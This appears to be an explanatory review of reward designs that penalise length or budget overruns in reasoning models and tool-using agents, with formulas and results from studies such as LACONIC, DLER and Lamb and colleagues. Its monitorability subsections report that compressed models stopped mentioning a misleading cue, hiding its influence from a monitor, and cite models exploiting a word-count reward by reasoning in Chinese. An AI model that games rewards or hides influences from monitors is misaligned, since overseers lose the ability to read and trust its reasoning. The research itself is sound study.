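If spending must never pass a limit, the developer needs an external stop, whether or not the agent has had budget training. If the agent gives up with most of its allowance left, or runs out before it delivers anything, the obvious first remedy is to show it its balance, which adds only a line of text per turn. Neither an external stop nor a visible balance will do much for an agent that lacks the skill the task requires. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for web research, scored 51.5% on BrowseComp, about twice the score of BATS with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the two did not have the same limit on calls.

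Training makes sense when an external planner works but is too expensive to run on every task. If a planner adds 4 cents per task and a $20,000 training run would make it unnecessary, training pays for itself after 500,000 tasks. Training therefore suits agents that handle many tasks with tools that rarely change. Liu, Tian and colleagues argue against training because tools and prices change, and an agent can't learn in advance how reliable a new tool will be. Varying the prices during training helps with price changes but not with unfamiliar tools.

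Training also makes sense when a model understands the budget but ignores it while working, as the script-writing agents did. It has to use the real work, because practice on the ball game didn't carry over. *BAGEN* found a similar limit when it trained small models to forecast costs. Training on examples of correct answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging feasibility on Sokoban from 25.5% to about 90%, but forecasters moved to a different task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward. Reinforcement learning without those examples failed completely, because the model either called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

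A developer judging such training should compare the trained agent with the original model, with the original model shown its balance and stopped at the same limit. On the software tasks with 50 calls, the Budget Tracker alone added 18.6 percentage points. A developer who used a model that could not see its balance as the baseline would have credited that gain to the training.

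## Length penalties in reasoning models

Budget training is simplest for a model that reasons without tools, because the model has few ways to shift its use from one resource to another. Differences between trained models then come mostly from the form of the penalty and how the developer ran the training.

### Five ways to charge for length

In the formulas below, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of tokens the model generates.

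Truncation stops the model at a limit of L tokens and scores whatever it has written by then:

reward = c if n ≤ L, otherwise 0

With a hard token limit, an answer that already fits earns nothing extra for being shorter, and a correct answer that runs one token over scores the same as a wrong one. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used several rounds of training and tightened the limit each time. This halved the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning on the AIME 2024 competition problems, with a 2% drop in performance.

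A fixed penalty takes some reward away from longer correct answers. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used one and needed only about 100 training steps. As the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes their reward, it ranks a model's attempts at the same problem by correctness and normalised length, so a shorter correct answer always scores higher. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, write a penalty of this kind as

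reward = c × (1 − α × σ((n − mean) / standard deviation))

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the correct answers in the group, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The coefficient α stays the same throughout training.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and penalised any departure from it:

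reward = c − α × (difference between n and the target)

This version, L1-Exact, penalises answers that are too short as well as too long. Another version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum.

The Kimi Team's 2025 model Kimi k1.5 learned from a comparison with its other attempts at the same problem. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the formula (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out):

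s = 0.5 − (n − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

reward = c + β × s

For a wrong answer, s is at most 0, so the answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

A learned multiplier is the adjustable price of a constrained MDP, applied to tokens. Liu and colleagues use it in LACONIC, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, developed a close relative:

reward = c − λ × max(0, n/B − 1)

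Here B is the token budget for the average answer.

The table gives the reward for five answers to one problem. The limit, target or budget is 2,000 tokens, α is 0.2 for the fixed penalty and 0.0002 for the target, β is 0.2, and λ is 0.4.

| Method | Correct, 500 tokens | Correct, 1,500 | Correct, 3,000 | Wrong, 500 | Wrong, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
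| Target in the prompt | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Comparison with other attempts | 1.1 | 1.02 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Learned multiplier | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |

The fixed penalty and the comparison with other attempts always favour the shortest correct answer. Both measure length relative to the model's current attempts, so the incentive to be brief stays as strong when answers get shorter. For example, Kimi's formula gives correct answers of 100, 110 and 120 tokens the same rewards as answers of 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200. Truncation and the learned multiplier stop rewarding further cuts once an answer is within the limit. With a target in the prompt, the shortest correct answer earns less than the one that runs 1,000 tokens over the target, so this reward trains a model to write the requested amount and gives it no incentive to use fewer tokens.

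### LACONIC with a budget of 2,000 tokens

Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and the training program stops every answer at 4,000. Liu and colleagues put a ceiling on the multiplier:

ceiling = B / (maximum length − B) = 2,000 / (4,000 − 2,000) = 1

A correct answer of 3,000 tokens is 50% over budget, so its cost is 0.5 and its reward is 1 − 0.5λ.

| Answer | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 (the ceiling) | λ = 2.5 (above it) |
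|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, 1,500 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the ceiling, λ could rise to 2.5 while answers were still too long, and the model would earn more for a short wrong answer than for a correct one of 3,000 tokens. The ceiling prevents this. When λ is 1, the longest possible correct answer ties with a short wrong one, and when λ is lower, every correct answer scores higher. In some tests with a budget of 1,500, Liu and colleagues set the ceiling at 0.3 or less, although the formula gives 0.6.

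They also clip the cost at zero, so every answer within budget has zero cost. The standard Lagrangian would use n/B − 1 without clipping, which is negative for answers under budget and so gives them a bonus. A wrong answer of 10 tokens would have a cost of −0.995. With λ at 0.6, below the ceiling, it would score about 0.6, while a correct answer of 4,000 tokens would score 0.4. On a problem the model never solves, the shortest wrong answer would always score highest.

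Something close to this happened when Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen mathematics model with the unclipped cost and a budget of 550 tokens. Its average answer fell below 10 tokens and its training accuracy dropped from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, presumably because the multiplier falls when answers are under budget. DeepScaleR-1.5B collapsed in a similar way with a budget of 1,500 tokens and finished at 47.4% accuracy, using 3,281 tokens per answer. With the clipped cost, it finished at 48.3% accuracy, using 2,119 tokens per answer.

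In theory, clipping can lower the success rate, because the model no longer maximises the exact objective for an average length limit. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the loss is at most the budget divided by the maximum length. In the example this bound is 2,000/4,000, or 50 percentage points, which is too loose to be reassuring, so the case for clipping rests on the experiments.

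### How much of the saving comes from the penalty

With the 2,000-token budget, LACONIC more than halved the length of DeepScaleR-1.5B's answers and lowered its accuracy by less than one point. In the same experiment, a control trained with ordinary GRPO, which has no length penalty, also gave much shorter answers, so the penalty may not account for the whole reduction.

| Training of DeepScaleR-1.5B | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
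|---|---|---|
| None | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length penalty | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 47.19% | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71% | 2,819 |
| L1-Max | 45.42% | 2,231 |
| LACONIC | 50.28% | 2,462 |

LACONIC saved 2,714 tokens, and the control saved 1,692, or 62% as many. The penalty added a further 29% cut in tokens and almost two percentage points of accuracy. On a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the control accounted for 72% of the saving.

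The control was also under pressure to shorten its answers, however. Its training program stopped answers at 4,000 tokens, and an answer cut off before reaching a result receives no reward, so the control was in effect a form of truncation. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports the same pattern with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Training without a penalty shortened answers, and adding a penalty shortened them further while preserving accuracy. A developer who compares a trained model only with the original will therefore attribute to the penalty a reduction in length that the cap caused.

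The change in accuracy also varied between benchmarks. LACONIC's accuracy fell by 4 points on AIME 2024 and by 3 on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, but rose by 4 on a benchmark called Minerva, which offset much of the loss in the overall average. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, LACONIC shortened answers by 46% relative to the GRPO control but lost 2.8 points of accuracy.

The trained models also exceeded their budgets in the tests. The one with a 2,000-token budget averaged 2,462 tokens, and one with a 1,000-token budget averaged 1,643. A limit on average length holds only for the mix of problems used in training, and the tests allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens.

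### Whether the price has to adjust

Liu and colleagues also tested constant multipliers with a budget of 1,000 tokens. With the multiplier fixed at 0.01, the model averaged 2,897 tokens and 45.6% accuracy. At 0.05, it averaged 1,528 tokens, but accuracy fell to 41.5%. With the adjustable multiplier, it averaged 1,643 tokens and 47.1% accuracy, 5.6 percentage points higher than at 0.05 with responses of nearly the same length.

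Leash clips the reward, which has the same effect as LACONIC's ceiling. Before any length penalty, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, and Leash keeps the final reward between those values. A wrong answer is already at −1, so its length makes no difference. A correct answer can never score below a wrong one, whatever the multiplier λ. With a target of 4,000 tokens and λ at 1, for example, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens has a penalty of 2 and scores −1, the same as a wrong answer.

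| Model and target length | Price | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Untrained | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | Constant | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | Adjustable | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 75.5% | 19,553 |
| Qwen3-4B, 12,000 tokens | Constant | 73.5% | 15,953 |
| Qwen3-4B, 12,000 tokens | Adjustable | 74.6% | 14,428 |
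| Qwen3-4B, 8,000 tokens | Constant | 69.9% | 12,072 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8,000 tokens | Adjustable | 70.1% | 12,042 |

The adjustable penalty gave shorter and more accurate answers with the looser target for Qwen3-4B, but it made almost no difference with the tighter one. There, the model lost more than 5 points of accuracy whether or not the penalty was adjustable. Adjusting the penalty saves the developer from searching for the right value, but it can't prevent a loss of accuracy if the problems need more tokens than the limit allows.

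In the run with the 4,000-token target, the multiplier peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450, so the reward barely penalized length. By then the model's training answers averaged about 2,000 tokens, half the target. The model seems to have learned a habit of brevity that outlasted the penalty. The habit was not rigid, since the same model averaged 6,779 tokens on AIME 2024.

### Plain truncation with a better training algorithm

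Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that researchers have put too much effort into designing length penalties. They used the simplest penalty, truncation at 4,000 tokens, and found three faults in the training algorithm.

One problem with truncation is that it adds noise. It turns many correct but long answers into failures, so rewards within a group vary more. Suppose only 1 attempt in 16 gives the right answer within the length limit. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, here 0.24, so the one success gets an advantage of 3.9. Liu, Dong and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, so one lucky attempt has less influence. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 3 points at a similar answer length.

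GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far an update can raise a token's probability, was also at fault. It held back only about 1% of tokens, but these included many words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that the model uses to start a new line of thought. Holding them back made the model settle too early on a narrow set of answers. Raising the upper clipping limit let it keep exploring.

The last fault was a lack of useful comparisons. Early in training, all 16 attempts failed on nearly half the problems, mostly because they reached the token limit. Later, all 16 succeeded on almost 40% of problems. Liu, Dong and colleagues discarded problems on which all the attempts failed or all succeeded, and drew new ones until the batch was full. Answers had settled at about 2,000 tokens without this step, although the limit was 4,000. After it was added, they shortened quickly and then lengthened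 again, using the tokens available.

With all three changes, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average answer fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 69.7%. When Liu, Dong and colleagues replaced truncation with other penalties, including L1-Max, the trade-off between accuracy and length changed, but no penalty was better on both. Truncation also required the least computation during training, because the program never has to generate the rest of a long answer.

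DLER didn't test a learned multiplier, but its results can be compared with LACONIC's because both teams trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the same 40,000 problems. Both measured the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 at about 30% before training. After DLER, accuracy was 34.4% with 3,551 tokens per answer. After LACONIC, with a budget of 1,500 tokens, it was 24.2% with 5,140 tokens per answer. The two runs differed in much besides the penalty, so they don't show whether truncation works better than a multiplier. They do support the view that the training algorithm can matter more than the penalty, and a developer could combine DLER's changes with LACONIC's reward.

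### Collapse under a fixed penalty

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the fixed penalty given earlier and α at 0.2. An early checkpoint averaged 81.9% over five benchmarks, the same as before training, with 55% of the tokens. But accuracy began to fall after 40 steps and averaged 68.5% by the end of the run. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 32.1%, and the average answer shrank from 15,326 tokens to 2,037. On GSM8K, a set of much easier problems, the final model still scored 94.6%, down from 95.4%, with about a tenth of the tokens, so a developer who tested only on easy problems would have thought the training had succeeded.

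Wrong answers never earned a higher reward than correct ones, which always earned more than 0.8. A likely explanation is that when every attempt at a problem is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes even a tiny length penalty as strong as a large one. The penalty also compares each answer with the current average, so it keeps favoring shorter answers however short they become. This would fit Dai and colleagues' observation that reasoning collapses quickly when training problems are too easy.

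Some developers limit the damage by penalizing length only in correct answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that an earlier method, Short-RL, became more stable this way, and calls the reason an open question. One plausible reason is that penalizing length in wrong answers teaches the model to give up quickly on problems it can't yet solve. Exempting wrong answers can't be a complete safeguard, though, because Dai and colleagues' penalty also applied only to correct answers.

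Their remedy, GRPO-λ, applies the length penalty only to the 20% of problems in each batch with the highest success rates (λ is a share of the batch, not a Lagrange multiplier). The rest get the plain reward for correctness. The model then averaged 83.4% accuracy with 53% of the original tokens and was still stable after 100 steps. This is only a little better than the early checkpoint of the ordinary run, so a developer who watches accuracy on hard problems and stops training in time can get most of the benefit without the new method.

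Other methods adjust the incentive to shorten responses over time. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening to prevent a collapse early in training, and a method by Su and Cardie adjusts the penalty's strength as the model's accuracy changes.

### Hard problems

Even when training stays stable, accuracy tends to drop most on the problems that need the most reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. L1-Exact lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on MATH-500, from 93.0%, and by 8.8 points on AIME 2024, from 52.3%. With Leash's tighter target, Qwen3-4B lost less than 3 points on AMC, an easier competition, and about 8 on AIME 2025.

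One response is to reduce the length penalty on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's success rate to measure difficulty. Its penalty applies only in a buffer zone just below the maximum length, where it grows from 0 to 1. For a correct answer, the method multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that solved the problem. A correct answer that ends halfway through the buffer zone scores 1 − 0.5 × 15/16 = 0.53 if 15 of 16 attempts succeeded, and 0.94 if only 2 did.

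Wrong answers get the full penalty however hard the problem is, so a long attempt that narrowly fails gets no discount. The trained model's reasoning was 30% to 50% shorter than the original's, and the trained model was more accurate on all four tests that Pardinas and colleagues highlight, which cover more than mathematics. But the original model had never been trained with reinforcement learning, so the gain in accuracy probably came more from that training than from the penalty.

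Liu, Dong and colleagues made the limit depend on difficulty. For a further 150 training steps, they set a limit of 2,000 tokens on problems that the model solved more than half the time and kept the limit at 4,000 for harder ones. This shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by another 10%, but its score on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

Li, Li and colleagues also allow for difficulty, and then decide which parts of an answer should bear the penalty. They divide the reasoning into steps and measure how much each step raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Most steps add little, and only 4% raise it by more than 0.5. The target length is the median of the correct answers to the same problem. If a correct answer is longer than that, its total penalty is

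P = λ × (n − target) / target

and each step's share of P is proportional to exp(−g/τ), where g is the step's gain and τ controls how sharply the shares differ. With τ at 0.5, a step that gains nothing takes 73% of the penalty and one that gains 0.5 takes 27%. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%, and its answers fell from 8,283 tokens to 4,072. It kept its accuracy on the hardest benchmarks, but used about 800 more tokens per answer than L1-Exact did.

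The quality of the training problems also limits what a penalty can achieve. DLER training on public data shortened the answers of a stronger model, Nemotron-8B, by 55%, but lowered its AIME 2024 score from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues recovered the loss without more training by keeping the largest quarter of the parameter changes, multiplying them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7%, with answers 46% shorter than the original's.

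### Whether the reasoning still predicts the model's answers

People also read a model's reasoning to learn why it gave an answer, and a length penalty might remove the parts they need. In October 2026, Lewis-Lim and colleagues published a test of whether this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems using ThinkPrune, L1 and Kimi's method, which compares each attempt with others. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for 15 settings in all.

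Their first measure is faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning reflects the way the model decides. Three other language models see a question and the trained model's answer, and predict its answer to a similar question. In one test the questions describe patients who may have diabetes, and the second patient might differ from the first only in genetic risk. The predictors do this with and without the trained model's reasoning on the first question, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

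faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the original Olmo3-7B, the reasoning raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38.4% of the possible improvement. The table gives faithfulness across seven tasks, with accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark in brackets.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% (92%) | 32.7% (89%) | 38.4% (92%) |
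| ThinkPrune | 29.6% (91%) | 29.0% (93%) | 38.5% (93%) |
| Comparison with other attempts | 33.1% (91%) | 23.0% (90%) | 29.7% (90%) |
| L1, target 512 | 30.6% (68%) | 24.6% (69%) | 21.5% (68%) |
| L1, target 1,000 | 26.4% (70%) | 24.3% (75%) | 21.3% (71%) |
| L1, target 3,000 | 25.3% (87%) | 26.4% (87%) | 20.3% (67%) |

Faithfulness was significantly lower in 11 of the 15 settings. L1 was used in nine of those 15 settings and lowered faithfulness significantly in eight, and it also reduced accuracy in mathematics by far the most. The other two methods lowered faithfulness significantly in three of their six settings. The total of 11 therefore overstates the risk for a method that keeps the model accurate. Training that compared each of Qwen3-8B's attempts with other attempts shortened its reasoning by 65% and raised its faithfulness.

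Faithfulness fell mainly because the models' answers became less consistent. If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can make its next answer predictable. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question to calculate an upper bound on how well any predictor could do. In 8 of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell, the drop in this bound explained more than half of the loss. Across all 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but only at 0.46 with the change in length.

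On the diabetes questions, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic glucose, about half for prediabetic glucose and a quarter for normal glucose. It still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer reliably matched the patient's glucose level. Faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

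Training also made the reasoning a somewhat worse guide for the predictors. When the change to the question altered the model's answer, reading the reasoning had misled them slightly even before training. Training lowered their accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with its original, not with a model given the same reinforcement learning without length pressure. As with LACONIC, the reinforcement learning itself might explain part of the effect, since training on competition mathematics alone could make a model less consistent at judging patients. But ThinkPrune used the same problems and algorithm as the other methods and caused one small loss across three models, so the stronger length pressure of the other methods probably caused much of the harm.

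### Whether a monitor can still detect outside influences

The second measure is monitorability, which here means whether another model can tell from the reasoning alone that something in the prompt influenced the answer. One test used prompts that revealed the user's opinions, directly or through material such as emails, so the model could adjust its advice to please the user. The other used 150 medical questions that included a misleading cue, such as a statement that most colleagues favour a wrong option.

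The score runs from 0 to 1:

score = detection rate × √(share correctly cleared without the cue × share correctly cleared with it)

The detection rate is adjusted for answers that the model would have given anyway. If a cue raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 50%, at least 60% of the cases with that answer are due to the cue. A monitor that flags 45% of all cases with that answer has a detection rate of 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

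Monitorability held up much better than faithfulness. When models were influenced by the user's opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. A model needs only one sentence to acknowledge that it is adapting to the user, and the shortened reasoning still tended to open with a summary of the user's views. On the medical questions, most models lost 0.1 or less. The exceptions were the three models trained using L1 with the 512-token target, which each lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

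The degree to which training compressed the reasoning mattered more than its final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Heavy compression hid the cue's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, and the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring it in 40% of the answers that matched the cue, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B still mentioned the cue but more often presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds.

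Training did not make the models more sycophantic, but it made some easier to mislead with medical cues. For Olmo3-7B trained by comparison with other attempts, the effect of a cue about the diagnosis doctors make most often rose by 15 percentage points. A monitor that works as well as before would then have more bad answers to catch.

Earlier evidence on how length penalties affect monitorability is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaufmann and colleagues, which found that penalizing reasoning above a set length reduced monitorability in toy tasks. They also cite MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found that penalizing the number of words had no consistent effect. Models in that study learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese, which a simple word count may undercount because it is written without spaces between words.

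None of the tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues involved an agent carrying out a long task. They considered using a benchmark in which agents pursue hidden objectives, but in preliminary trials even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete its tasks reliably enough for a useful evaluation.

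## Training tool-using agents against a stated budget

A model that answers in one go only has to decide how much to write, but an agent with tools has to divide its budget among many turns without knowing what each will return. To test whether training can teach this, Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters under eleven rewards. Ten of the rewards depend on the budget, and the eleventh depends only on success. Within each setting, all the models had the same prompts, budgets and training algorithm, so the differences between them come from the reward and chance.

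### How the agent learns its budget

Most of the training took place in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Spotify and Venmo. The agent carries out a user's request by writing Python code, one block per turn. The prompt states the total budget, and after every turn the environment adds a line with the amount remaining, much as budgeted MDPs add the balance to the state. If the agent overspends, the line shows that nothing remains and how far over budget it is. With every reward except truncation, the rollout continues after overspending until the agent declares the task complete or reaches the 40-turn limit (50 for the smaller model).

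The budget covers one of three resources, and the prompt gives different advice for each:

| Budget for | What a turn costs | Advice in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1, however many calls the code makes | Put independent calls in one block |
| API calls (requests to an app) | 1 per call, including calls that look up documentation | Don't look up the same thing twice or make a call just in case |
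| Tokens | Everything the agent writes, including its reasoning | Before each step, state how many tokens it will use |

Lamb and colleagues trained a separate model for each resource. Reasoning does not count against a budget for steps or calls, but a cap of 768 thinking tokens (512 for the smaller model) limits how much work the agent can shift into reasoning.

The six budgets were the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the measured spending of an agent trained for success alone. For the larger model, the step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. About 1% of the success-only agent's rollouts would fit within the tightest budget and 90% within the loosest. This method suits other projects too, because an agent learns nothing from a budget that every rollout already meets and very little from one that no successful rollout can meet.

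For each task, the training program draws one of the six budgets at random and samples eight rollouts with that budget. The update compares these eight rollouts only with one another, so it never penalises an agent for using more steps under a budget of 29 than under a budget of 10.

Lamb and colleagues also trained agents in BabyAI, a grid of rooms with doors and objects, where the budget is measured in turns and one turn can contain several moves. The agent doesn't see the results of its moves until the turn ends. One unrecognised move cancels the whole turn, which still counts against the budget.

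### Ten scores for the same rollout

In the table, the budget is 10 steps. R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, c is the number of steps divided by the budget, and the excess is c − 1 when the agent is over budget and 0 otherwise. Λ is a penalty weight that the training program adjusts, and σ is the logistic function.

| Reward | Formula | Success, 8 steps | Success, 13 steps | Failure, 8 steps | Failure, 13 steps |
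|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | R, with a stop at the budget | 1 | 0 (stopped at 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | R within budget, 0 beyond it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R within budget, −1 beyond it | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rate | R, minus Λ if over budget | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 to 0 |
| Linear-Mag | R − 0.5 × excess | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Dual | R − 0.5 × excess, minus Λ if over budget | 1 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0 | −0.65 to −0.15 |
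| Exp-Mag | R × e^(−2 × excess) | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2 × excess) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.40 | −0.65 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c/2) | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.40 | −0.65 |

Linear-Mag and Dual cap the excess at 1, so an agent that uses 20 steps and one that uses 30 receive the same penalty.

Only the Sigmoid and Linear-Cost rewards fall with each step taken within the budget. Under the other eight, a success in 2 steps earns the same reward as a success in 10, so they train an agent to stay within its budget but not to use fewer steps than it allows. Linear-Cost encourages less saving when the user sets a larger budget, because each step lowers the reward by 0.05 with a budget of 10 but by only 0.017 with a budget of 29.

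Sigmoid and Linear-Cost are almost the same reward. Near the budget, σ(2(c − 1)) is very close to c/2, and the two charges differ by at most 0.12 if the agent uses no more than twice its budget.

Rate and Dual keep a separate price for each of the six budgets and aim for overspending in 5% of rollouts. For the larger model, the rule after each update is

new price = old price + 0.06 × (share of rollouts over budget − 0.05)

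with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 for Rate or 0.5 for Dual. If 55% of rollouts overspend, the price rises by 0.03 per update and reaches Dual's ceiling in 17 updates. If none overspend, it falls by only 0.003, so it would need 167 updates to return to zero. The main runs lasted 120. A price that reached its ceiling early therefore could not return to zero, even if the agent never overspent again.

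Dual adds a charge for the size of the overrun because a flat charge sometimes leaves every rollout with the same reward. If four rollouts all fail after 12, 14, 18 and 25 steps, Rate charges each one the same Λ, and every advantage is zero. Dual's second charge subtracts 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, which gives advantages of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The agent then learns to overspend by less, which is a useful start when it can't yet finish any attempt within a tight budget.

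### When a failure scores higher than a late success

Of the ten, only Gate-Neg always scores a failure in 8 steps (0) higher than a success in 13 (−1). Gate and truncation score the two equally, as does Rate when its price is at the ceiling. The other six score the success higher.

The right order depends on what happens when a deployed agent reaches the limit. If a program stops the agent there, a late success is worth nothing and Gate's scores are accurate. If an overrun only makes the user wait a little longer, a success in 13 steps deserves most of the reward, as under Sigmoid-Gate. Gate-Neg fits cases where exceeding the budget is itself harmful.

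The two gates lead to different decisions near the limit. Suppose an agent has little budget left and, if it continues, has a 30% chance of succeeding within budget, a 40% chance of overspending and a 30% chance of failing within budget. Under Gate, continuing has an expected reward of 0.3 and giving up earns 0, so the agent should continue. Under Gate-Neg, the expected reward for continuing is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so it should give up.

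The averages over many rollouts show the same difference:

average Gate reward = within-budget success

average Gate-Neg reward = within-budget success + compliance − 1

Under Gate-Neg, a percentage point of compliance therefore adds as much to the average reward as a percentage point of within-budget success. An agent with 60% within-budget success and 80% compliance averages 0.40, while one with 55% and 90% averages 0.45, so training favours the second agent even though it solves fewer tasks within budget.

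A charge within the budget can also make an agent give up early. With a budget of 10, Linear-Cost charges 0.25 for five more steps, so an agent with a 20% chance of success does better by stopping. Stopping early can be desirable, since an economical agent should abandon a task when the likely benefit no longer justifies the resources needed, but the designer should consider this effect when setting the charge.

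### Which rewards worked

The untrained models did poorly even though they could see their remaining budget. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. With token budgets, the larger model stayed within the limit less than half the time. Training for success alone helped, but the resulting agent spent about the same whatever budget the prompt stated. The stronger budget rewards led to higher within-budget success and compliance than training for success alone.

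Lamb and colleagues compared the ten budget rewards in eight settings, combining two model sizes with four kinds of budget (AppWorld steps, calls and tokens, and BabyAI turns). At each budget, they measured how far each reward's within-budget success fell below that of the best reward. Regret is the average of these gaps.

| Reward | Highest success at a budget | Within 2 points of the highest | Regret (percentage points) |
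|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 10.8% of the time | 38.8% of the time | 2.92 |
| Gate | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 11.6% | 39.3% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | 14.0% | 39.2% | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | 7.8% | 22.9% | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | 16.1% | 26.0% | 6.00 |
| Rate | 3.1% | 26.0% | 7.46 |
| Truncation | 6.6% | 20.5% | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | 3.1% | 6.5% | 14.01 |

Lamb and colleagues find Gate surprisingly competitive for such a simple rule. One reason may be that its average reward is exactly what they tested, within-budget success, while most of the other rewards also count other things.

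Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance, but it lost some successes, giving it an average regret of 6 points. It still came first more often than any reward except Sigmoid-Gate, so that average must include budgets where it fell far behind.

Linear-Mag did poorly because its penalty for overspending is low. With a budget of 10, the penalty is 0.05 per extra step, so overspending is worthwhile whenever one more step raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Linear-Cost has the same penalty per step beyond the budget, up to twice the budget, and differs only in that it also penalizes steps within the budget. Its regret was about 10 points lower. Lamb and colleagues conclude from the results for Linear-Cost and Sigmoid that early pressure to finish does not necessarily improve within-budget success. That is true in comparison with Gate or Dual, but early pressure does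 seem to help when the penalty for overspending is low.

The order of the top few rewards is uncertain because most comparisons use one training run per reward. When Lamb and colleagues repeated one AppWorld setting with two more random seeds, the three Linear-Mag runs differed by around 10 points at intermediate budgets and the Sigmoid-Gate runs by a few points, though Sigmoid-Gate still beat Linear-Mag at most budgets. Dual's lead over Gate is only 0.41 points, which is smaller than the 0.56-point gap between the nearly identical Sigmoid and Linear-Cost. A developer could reasonably start with Gate, which has no prices to adjust, and try Dual if too few rollouts succeed within the tightest budgets.

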